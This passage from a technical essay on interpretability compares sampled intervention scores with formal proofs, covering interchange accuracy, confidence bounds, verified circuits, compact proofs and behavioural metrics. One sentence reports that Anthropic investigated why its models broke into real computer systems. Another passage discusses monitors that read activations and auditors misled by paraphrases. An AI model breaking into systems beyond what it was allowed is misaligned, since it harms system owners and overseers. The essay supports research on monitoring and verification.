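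Some of this ambiguity follows from the definitions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that any invertible change of coordinates gives an exact transformation of a model, and that an abstraction of the original carries over to the transformed model. Exactness alone therefore can't show which coordinates are the network's own. Parasite features are a separate problem, because even a unique alignment could be parasitic.

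A more modest response is to test whether two models share an interpretation without saying what it is, as Sun and Toneva (2026) do in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They create variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. If a model's activations resemble the other model's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, they treat the two models as equivalent.

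Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. But the measure compares activations up to a linear transformation, so this method also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

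Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state such assumptions openly and to specify what quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Showing that a change to a language model's activations makes it refuse requests supports a claim about the conditions tested. It does not show that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

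Lin and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, summarize the problem as "validation is not identification". A good score shows what happened after an intervention, but not why that result singles out one mechanism. They examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, found no such section either, but it relied on titles and abstracts, so it reveals little about the full texts. Both samples were chosen by hand.

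Lin and Liu list two assumptions for causal abstraction: that the correspondence holds under intervention, and that the search finds real alignments instead of statistical artefacts. The theorem on unrestricted maps suggests adding to this list the class of maps that the researchers allowed and their reason for expecting the network to store information in that form.

In software, having several correct descriptions causes no trouble. The hour-and-minute clock implements both an hour clock and a looser specification that lets the hour jump to any value from 1 to 12. Each is a requirement and the clock meets both, so nobody needs to decide which is its real specification.

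The two algorithms for the AND network are rival accounts of how it works. In the first, the network combines copies of the inputs, and in the second, it checks whether they differ. Someone who only needs to know the network's outputs can use either. But a developer who wants to edit the network, or predict how further training will change it, could go wrong by choosing the second.

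## Proofs over all cases and scores on sampled interventions

Even if nobody disputes the researchers' map and every swap they try succeeds, they know less than someone with a refinement proof, because the proof covers every step the program can take and they have tried only some of the swaps.

### The two claims as formulas

Let *f* be a refinement mapping and *I* an invariant that holds in every reachable state. Write *s* → *t* if a system can step from *s* to *t*. The step condition on *f* is then

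for all *s* and *t*: if *I*(*s*) and *s* → *t*, then *f*(*s*) → *f*(*t*) or *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*).

The first arrow refers to the implementation and the second to the specification.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average. For each swap *i*, let *m*(*i*) be 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output, and 0 if they don't. If *P*(*i*) is the probability of drawing swap *i*, then

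IIA = Σ *P*(*i*) *m*(*i*),

where the sum runs over all swaps. Someone has to choose *P*, and the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give works with any choice.

One illegal step makes the first formula false, while one failing swap lowers IIA only by the probability of that swap. If there are finitely many swaps, each with a positive probability, an IIA of exactly 100% means that all of them succeed. With a continuous range of inputs, IIA can be 100% even though some swaps fail, because the failing swaps together may have probability zero. Similarly, the network that computes the larger of two numbers had an IIA of 0% under its first alignment, even though a swap succeeds there whenever the base and the source have the same difference.

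### What a perfect sample leaves open

In practice, researchers estimate the sum from a sample. If a swap fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent swaps all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.0003 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 5%. In general, the chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* swaps without a failure, 3/*n* is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hear of a series of operations without complications.

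After 10,000 perfect swaps, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures, even if the uses resembled the tests. The true rate may be far lower, but the sample is too small to establish that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an event is much rarer than 1 in *n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains no instances of it, so we can't use the sample to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

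If a system will be used *N* times, the same rule requires 3*N* successful tests for 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one, so the tests would outnumber the uses. Long before language models, Butler and Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Faster testing helps if the system rarely receives an input. They calculate that at one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days. Faster testing helps less with a popular language model, which receives inputs all the time.

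Better sampling methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a small language model outputs a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method divides a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be divided into nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. The estimate has no guaranteed margin of error, because the new activations come from a fitted statistical model and may not match those that real text produces. Methods that search through texts rather than activations often find no text that triggers the event, and so estimate its probability as zero.

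### Checking every case

If there are few enough swaps, one can try them all. The hierarchical equality puzzle with three shapes has only 81 inputs and 531,441 swaps of both equality variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks every swap on their handmade network. This check is a proof by cases, as conclusive as the earlier algebraic argument. It also covers rounding errors, which the algebra leaves out, because it runs the network with the computer's own arithmetic.

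Understanding the network makes the check much shorter. The output depends only on the two groups of neurons that represent the equality variables. Each group has only seven possible activation vectors, so checking 49 combinations covers every swap.

Testing every case is impossible for language models, even on short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts and about 10⁹⁴ pairs of a base and a source. A billion computers, each testing a billion texts per second, would need more than 10²¹ years to test all the texts.

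The 3/*n* rule doesn't depend on how many cases there are, which makes sampling useful. Ten thousand randomly sampled cases with no failures put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, whether there are half a million cases or 10⁴⁷. But if the cases are 10⁴⁷ texts, a bound of 0.03% means that up to 3 × 10⁴³ of them could still fail.

A proof can cover that many cases by treating them in groups, as the induction on binary numbers did. Software that verifies neural networks does this for ranges of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such software to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, with guarantees that hold throughout a continuous range.

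### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers who can't check every case can still report how uncertain their average score is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method that starts by writing the reported score as an expected value over stated distributions of inputs and of interventions. Each test's score must lie between 0 and 1, as it does for IIA.

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, researchers look at the results as they arrive and may stop when they like them, which makes the stated confidence too high. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true average is at least 95%, so researchers can look at the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

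The simplest construction divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving less to the larger ones. A more efficient construction uses bets. For each possible value of the average, we imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each test, bets that the score will be higher or lower than that value. If the value is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects a value once its gambler reaches 20 dollars.

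Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. Four compression methods each removed some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, leaving 64, 128 or 256. Each of the 12 compressed networks served as a high-level model of the original. A test took two images and swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability, in both networks, then compared the digits they predicted. The results for three of the methods, with 256 units left, were:

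| How the network was compressed | IIA when half the units are swapped | IIA when a tenth are swapped | Tests needed to certify 90% in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 |
| Merging units | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 |
| Keeping random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 249 |

None of the 12 networks could be certified at 90% when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, but at least six could when the chance was 10%. The networks and the maps were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the distribution of interventions. Swapping half the units probably creates combinations far from any that an image produces, but the definition of IIA doesn't favor either test.

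The choice of score can also matter. In another experiment with half the units swapped, fidelity was 67.4% when Asiaee counted changed answers and 57.8% when Asiaee compared predicted probabilities, a larger difference than chance could explain. With milder swaps, the two scores agreed within the margin of error.

"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in program verification. A network certified at 90% may fail one test in ten, and there is a 5% risk that even this limit is wrong. The certificate is still more informative than an average alone. In a direct comparison with half the units swapped, merging units gave an error rate 3.3 percentage points lower than keeping random ones. The simpler construction's margin of 6.7 points is too wide to show which method is better, but the betting construction's margin of 1.6 points is narrow enough to show that merging is.

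Asiaee also examined five circuits in GPT-2 Small for sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Each consists of 3 to 13 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Each test ran the model on an altered sentence, copied in the activations of the circuit's heads from the original sentence, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. The circuits' averages ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%, and Asiaee certified all five at 95% after 357 to 1,545 tests. An average of 97% could mean that the heads restore nearly all of the preference in every sentence, or all of it in most sentences and none in a few.

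### Failures that cluster

In an earlier study of the same task, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the worst cases. They took a published circuit for the task, ran it on one sentence, and gave the rest of the model activations from another. They did this for a million pairs of sentences and measured how far the predictions differed from the full model's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average difference was 5.2 and the largest was 14.6.

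The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are usually dormant but become active in romantic contexts. The sentences they tested mention only eight objects, so other objects could cause worse failures. By contrast, a circuit for completing a range of years gave the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases.

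These results don't contradict Asiaee's, because one score compares the preference between two names and the other compares the predictions for every possible next word. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also paired sentences with different objects and places, whereas earlier work had changed only the names.

They calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile of the error with 95% confidence. The errors in the worst 1% of cases can still lie anywhere above that bound. Their million pairs combine 1,000 sentences with 1,000 others, so for this calculation they count them as only 1,000 independent samples. The 3/*n* rule also requires independent samples, so it needs the same care when many swaps reuse a small set of inputs.

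Testers can also sample likely failures more often. In Asiaee's version, some tests come from the stated distribution and the rest from one that favours suspicious interventions. If this mixture makes a swap ten times as likely, its result counts a tenth as much, so the expected score stays the same. In a small comparison with five runs per method, directed sampling brought no clear gain. Showing that a poor model's fidelity was below 70% took a median of 118 tests when the sampler learned from earlier failures, and 88 with plain sampling. Certifying a good model at 90% took 3,800 and 1,217 tests respectively.

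Because of the reweighting, failures that are rare under the stated distribution hardly change the score, even if a search finds a whole family of them. Researchers therefore need to report such failures separately.

### Attackers and changed conditions

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. If one text in 10⁴⁷ makes a model misbehave, its rarity doesn't matter once somebody finds it, because they can reuse and share it. A claim about all inputs covers this case. The seL4 theorem allows for malicious programs, and *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* describes a similar use of proof for Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. Amazon's engineers proved key properties of the boundary between a customer's system and the host machine, and these hold whatever the customer's system does.

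A change in the distribution of inputs can also invalidate a score. If no case becomes more than *c* times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of *c*. For example, if *c* is 100, a limit of 0.03% becomes 3%. If cases appear that the tests could never have included, the score no longer limits the failure rate.

Ordinary use is such a change, because nobody swaps activations then. A swap reproduces a normal run when the base and the source are the same input. If we draw both independently and uniformly, this happens on average once in 81 swaps for the shapes puzzle, but once in 10⁴⁷ for texts of ten tokens. A high IIA on random swaps therefore gives no direct evidence about a language model's normal runs, so researchers have to measure agreement on those separately.

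A proof over all cases holds regardless of how often each case occurs, but only for the cases it includes. The exhaustive check of the shapes network covers any mixture of triangles, squares and pentagons, but no other shapes.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method for finding circuits that are guaranteed to stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This protects against results that depend on a few examples, but it does not guarantee that the circuit describes what the model does on new inputs.

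### Refinement checked by testing

Most software has no refinement proof either, and engineers sometimes check refinement by sampling. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* for ShardStore, a program of more than 40,000 lines that stores customers' data for Amazon's S3 service. They considered a full proof impractical because the system is so large and changes so often.

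Their specifications are small programs, about 1% as long as the implementation. For example, a lookup table specifies an elaborate index on disk. A test runs the same random sequence of operations on both programs, compares the results after each operation, and checks that both hold the same data. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before every release. If 30 million independent sequences succeed, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate for such sequences below one in ten million.

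These and related checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers. One bug lost data only if a crash occurred while a piece of data extended just past the end of a disk page and part of a random identifier matched a marker the program uses to find data. Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge that random tests can miss bugs and can check only the states they can reach.

This is the same kind of evidence that IIA provides, but the engineers use it differently. They treat every failure as a bug, while interpretability researchers may report an average of 90% as a success. The engineers also choose their distribution to expose failures, not to represent normal use. Completely random requests would almost never ask for data that the test had stored, so the engineers make requests for stored data more likely. They also favor sizes close to that of a disk page.

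Amazon can accept some remaining risk here because S3 keeps copies of each customer's data on several machines, so a crash bug on one machine doesn't destroy the data. An average is also enough for some uses of interpretability. In the Alpaca study, the best algorithm had an IIA of 90% and another had 70%. A researcher deciding which to investigate further doesn't need a proof that the better one always works. But an inspector who has to rule out that a model will help with dangerous requests needs more than an average, because the people who make such requests will look for the exceptions.

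## Proofs about the internal workings of networks

Software for verifying neural networks usually proves local claims, for example that small changes to one image do not affect the network's answer. It needs the network's weights but no understanding of how the network works. Since 2024, researchers have tried to use such understanding to prove claims about all inputs, and to prove that simplified versions of a network's parts match the originals.

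### Compact proofs

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a network on all of them is enough to prove its accuracy. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Larger models have far too many possible inputs for this method, so they looked for proofs that need less computation.

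Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. An explanation of the network helps in designing the program. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but tends to be low.

Each of these networks has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, so the largest number dominates the average, and the head copies it to the output.

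This structure makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on all of certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. (The last number matters because the network gives its answer at that position.) For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, the simpler inputs include 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The program therefore goes through combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also calculates many intermediate results once and reuses them.

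| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose more because they replace exact calculations with worst cases that may not be able to occur together, as in the interval analysis of the network that computes the larger of two numbers. The better version of the third proof avoids some of this loss by grouping terms that depend on the same number before taking the minimum.

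Small errors that nobody can explain cause more trouble. The matrix that determines attention has one dominant pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the network gets this matrix by multiplying several others. Simplifying each of those separately saves computation, but the proof must then allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

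### Proofs as tests of explanations

A better explanation should give a higher bound or a shorter proof, so researchers can use these proofs to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging interpretability research, points out that this comparison works for causal explanations found by any method.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did this for 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. The verifying program takes the weights and an explanation of what each neuron does, then works as follows:

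1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealized network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. For each input, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the difference. On these, the real network must be right.

The idealized network's symmetry makes its lead the same for every input, so running it once is enough to find that lead. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

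The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but could prove nothing for about half, many of which turned out to deviate from the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for all 100. Its proponents had tested it with interventions and found no evidence against it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation cannot be true, and the results were qualitatively similar.

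The two kinds of test therefore complement each other. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is weak evidence against it, because the program may have assumed a needlessly bad worst case for whatever the explanation left open. Intervention tests give strong evidence when an explanation fails them and weaker evidence when it passes.

### From toy tasks to a language model

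In both studies, people had to work out the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers at once using a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The recipe limits the gap between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's version of them. If the gap is at most ε after one layer, then after the next it is at most

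*K*ε + *t*,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and *t* limits the new error that arises in that layer. If *K* is 3, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81 in four layers, even without any new errors.

Part of *t* comes from features that act on the same neuron, since their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the input that a neuron received from features. A crosscoder trained to concentrate this input raised the share to 80%, but its reconstruction error was about 20% higher. But the recipe gives informative bounds only within a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately), not for the whole model.

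### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers usually test a circuit within a network by switching off everything else and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the samples with queries to a verifier.

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of a bad output, and determines whether any input in the range produces a bad output. To check a circuit, Hadad, Katz and Bassan place a copy of the network beside the original, fix everything outside the circuit in the copy at a constant such as 0, and feed both the same input. An output counts as bad if the two sets of scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If the verifier proves that no image within small regions around given images produces a bad output, the circuit matches the network to within that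 tolerance throughout those regions.

Their search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out if the verifier can still prove a match. They tested this on standard image-recognition networks and compared it with the same search using sampled images instead of the verifier.

| Images | Matches throughout the range (sampling) | Components (sampling) | Components (proof) | Time (proof) |
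|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits found with the verifier match throughout the range, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found fail on some inputs close to the images on which they passed.

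Fixing the other components at 0 is arbitrary, because they may never all be 0 in normal use. In another query, the circuit runs on one image while the components outside it take the values that the full network gives them on any image in the range. Passing this query proves, for infinitely many interchange interventions at once, that copying these components' activations from any source in the range leaves the output almost unchanged. Of the circuits found by fixing the other components at 0 or at their average values, between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the images and the constant. All the circuits found with the verifier passed.

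Hadad, Katz and Bassan also ask when a circuit is as small as possible. In their toy example, a network combines the outputs of six components with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals the input *x*₂. Three of the components form a correct circuit. One computes *x*₂, and the other two both compute *x*₁ and cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

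A search that removes one component at a time can therefore get stuck. They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching, and they give conditions on the two queries that guarantee this property. Even then, a network may contain several minimal circuits. In the toy example, one component computes *x*₁ and another computes *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Together they also give the right output, but neither does alone, so minimality doesn't determine which circuit is the mechanism.

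Verifiers are complicated programs and have had bugs, so it is useful for them to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for verifiers that simplify a network before analyzing it.

### Replacement networks for language models

In language models, a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, so researchers tend to study a more readable substitute. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations with a few active features from a long list and reconstructs the activations from them. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature.

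*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how this can mislead a safety auditor. In its example, the features active for a request about growing a pathogen culture describe pathogens. When the wording changes slightly, the main features describe workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

They measured this effect in five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For sparse autoencoders, the average over layers was:

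| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that the lists share about five of their 20 features. Some of the change may be real, because the underlying model can process a paraphrase differently. Replacing one word changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

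Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the gap between a layer and its substitute. For each sentence, they considered every point in the region spanned by the activations from a set of paraphrases. They looked for the smallest δ for which the verifier could prove that no activation in the layer's output differs from the substitute's by more than δ. They also searched for points with a large gap, because δ cannot be smaller than the gap at any point in the region.

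Their main results are for GPT-2. In an early layer, they proved that the sparse autoencoder's error is below 1, which is about how much paraphrasing changes the activations. The error grows in later layers, to the point where they doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. The gaps that the search found grow as well, so the increase isn't only due to loose bounds from the verifier.

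Training the autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered the provable limit by about 90% in layer 6. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 14. But the verifier could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features stay in the top 20 for every point in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to instability in the model itself, since the retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely.

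These proofs do not yet combine into one for the whole model. Combining them requires showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region that the next block's proof covers. That region plays the role of an invariant in a program proof, which each step has to preserve. Ladner and Althoff built each region from sampled paraphrases, so the outputs of earlier blocks are not guaranteed to stay inside it, and at layer 6 the region is about five times too small. A larger region would loosen the bound on the gap, and the next block would then need a larger region too. Ladner and Althoff propose retraining parts of the model to keep its outputs within tighter limits.

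### What these proofs leave out

None of these results proves a causal abstraction whose high-level model is an algorithm a person can follow. Gross and colleagues prove only how often a network is right. Wu and colleagues come closer, because their idealized network follows an explicit explanation. They prove that its outputs are close to the real network's, but they do not consider interventions.

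A certified circuit consists of the network's own components, so certifying it requires neither a map nor an account of what the components compute. For a replacement network, the proof covers numbers but not the labels on the features, so a feature labelled "pathogen" could respond to something else. Ladner and Althoff warn that a faithful substitute may also have no feature for something unsafe. To establish that a model never helps with a dangerous request, an inspector would need a further proof that connects the circuit or the features to an algorithm.

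A verifier could in principle produce such a proof for a small network. One would run copies of the network on a base input and a source input, swap the activations assigned to a variable, and have the verifier check whether any pair of inputs leads to an output that differs from the algorithm's. For the pairs puzzle, this would extend the exhaustive check of triangles, squares and pentagons to a continuous range of shapes.

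### Networks built to match an algorithm

Programmers seldom write a program first and look for its specification afterwards. One can build networks in the same order, starting with the algorithm.

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns programs into transformer weights that carry them out. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. For example, a program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages these values. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the activations, so researchers know the alignment map from the start and can test whether their methods recover it. Leroy proved the CompCert compiler correct, but Lindner and colleagues give no such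 proof for Tracr.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which adds swaps to ordinary training. A swap copies the values of some neurons from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Researchers first assign parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, and training then adjusts the weights so that each swap has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in the algorithm. In one task, the network sees a picture of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should report. If some neurons represent the top-left digit, copying their values from a second picture should make the network report the digit in the first picture that the second picture's top-left digit selects.

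Distributed alignment search uses the same kind of swap but adjusts the map instead of the network. Training the network with a fixed map avoids the danger that a flexible map will create the match by itself. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the error on swaps reaches its minimum in this training, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, training covers only a sample of swaps, so the network still needs a proof for the rest. Both methods also require a known algorithm, and nobody can write one for most of what a language model does.

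### A shift in priorities

A compact proof requires a nearly complete explanation of the network, because it must hold even in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Meanwhile, some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking such explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

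Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer reveal problems. According to Lindsey, this makes the need for good monitors that read a model's activations directly more urgent. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, for instance why they broke into real computer systems.

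Others think full understanding is still within reach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, and that one can study most neurons directly, even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers would not need replacement networks, or proofs that those networks match the originals.

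## Measuring how far an abstraction is from exact

Exact relations between two systems fail at the smallest numerical difference. Suppose one machine gets through each day without crashing with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.89, and neither restarts after a crash. Bisimulation for probabilistic systems requires equal probabilities, so the two machines are not bisimilar, and the result would be the same if the second probability were 0.10. Probabilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, and a network's activations almost never exactly match an algorithm's numbers.

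The same difficulty arises for decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions and earns rewards. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dishwashing robot. Changing the kitchen wallpaper produces a bisimilar state because it doesn't affect the task. But if the robot were even slightly more likely to drop a plate with the new wallpaper, the two states would no longer be bisimilar.

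### Distances between probabilistic systems

A behavioural pseudometric replaces the yes-or-no relation of bisimilarity with a distance between states. Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden developed the idea in *Metrics for Labelled Markov Processes* (2004), as did van Breugel and Worrell in *A Behavioural Pseudometric for Probabilistic Transition Systems* (2005). It is a pseudometric because two different states can have distance 0, which happens exactly when they are bisimilar.

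In a simple version, two states that look different from outside have distance 1. For states *s* and *t* that look the same,

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *c* · *W*(*P*ₛ, *P*ₜ).

Here *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ are the probability distributions over next states from *s* and *t*, and *c* is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later differences. *W* is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an amount of probability from state *u* to state *v* adds that amount times *d*(*u*, *v*) to the total. Since *d* appears on both sides, the distance is a fixed point of the equation. To find it, we start with distance 0 between states that look the same and apply the equation repeatedly.

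For the two machines, let *d* be the distance between their running states. Turning 0.90 running and 0.10 crashed into 0.89 running and 0.11 crashed means matching 0.89 of one running state with the other, at cost *d*, and moving 0.01 from running to crashed, at cost 1. The equation is therefore

*d* = *c*(0.89*d* + 0.01).

With *c* = 0.9, repeated application gives 0.009, 0.016, 0.022 and so on, and each round includes one more day. The limit is 0.009/0.199, or about 0.045.

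The distance is useful because it limits how much the two systems can differ in any property that a matching logic can express. A formula in this logic has a value between 0 and 1 in each state. The formula "running" has the value 1 in a running state and 0 in a crashed one, and "next φ" has the value *c* times the expected value of φ after one step. Other formulas take the smaller of two values, subtract a value from 1, or lower it by a constant. For every formula φ,

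|φ(*s*) − φ(*t*)| ≤ *d*(*s*, *t*).

The proof is by induction on the formula. If the bound holds for φ, then moving some probability from *u* to *v* changes the expected value of φ by at most that amount times *d*(*u*, *v*). The total change is at most *W*, so the values of "next φ" differ by at most *c* · *W*, which is *d*. The other operations cannot increase a difference. For example, "running in three days" has the value 0.531 for the first machine and 0.514 for the second. The difference of 0.017 is within the limit of 0.045.

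The discount can hide differences that matter in the long run. With *c* = 0.9, the distance between a machine that never crashes and one that crashes each day with probability 0.001 is only 0.009, yet the second machine will certainly crash at some point. With *c* = 1, the distance is 1.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) defines a similar distance for decision processes. The distance between two states is the difference in reward plus the discounted *W*, for the action that makes this sum largest. With suitable weights, it bounds the difference between the total discounted rewards that the best strategy can earn from the two states. If each machine earns 1 per day while it runs, and the discount is 0.9, the first is worth 5.263 and the second 5.025. The bound is exact here, because the distance and the difference in worth are both 0.238.

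Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for a learned abstract model. Let *r* be the model's largest error in predicting a reward and δ its largest error in predicting the next abstract state. Let *L* limit how fast the value of a strategy changes with the abstract state, and let γ be the discount. Then the model's estimate of that value is wrong by at most

(*r* + γ*L*δ)/(1 − γ).

If *r* and δ are both 0.01 and *L* is 1, this is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 and 1.99 for γ = 0.99. Both *r* and δ are worst cases over all observations and actions. Average errors would not be enough, because a strategy might repeatedly take the agent to the few states where the model is badly wrong.

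### Distances between trajectories

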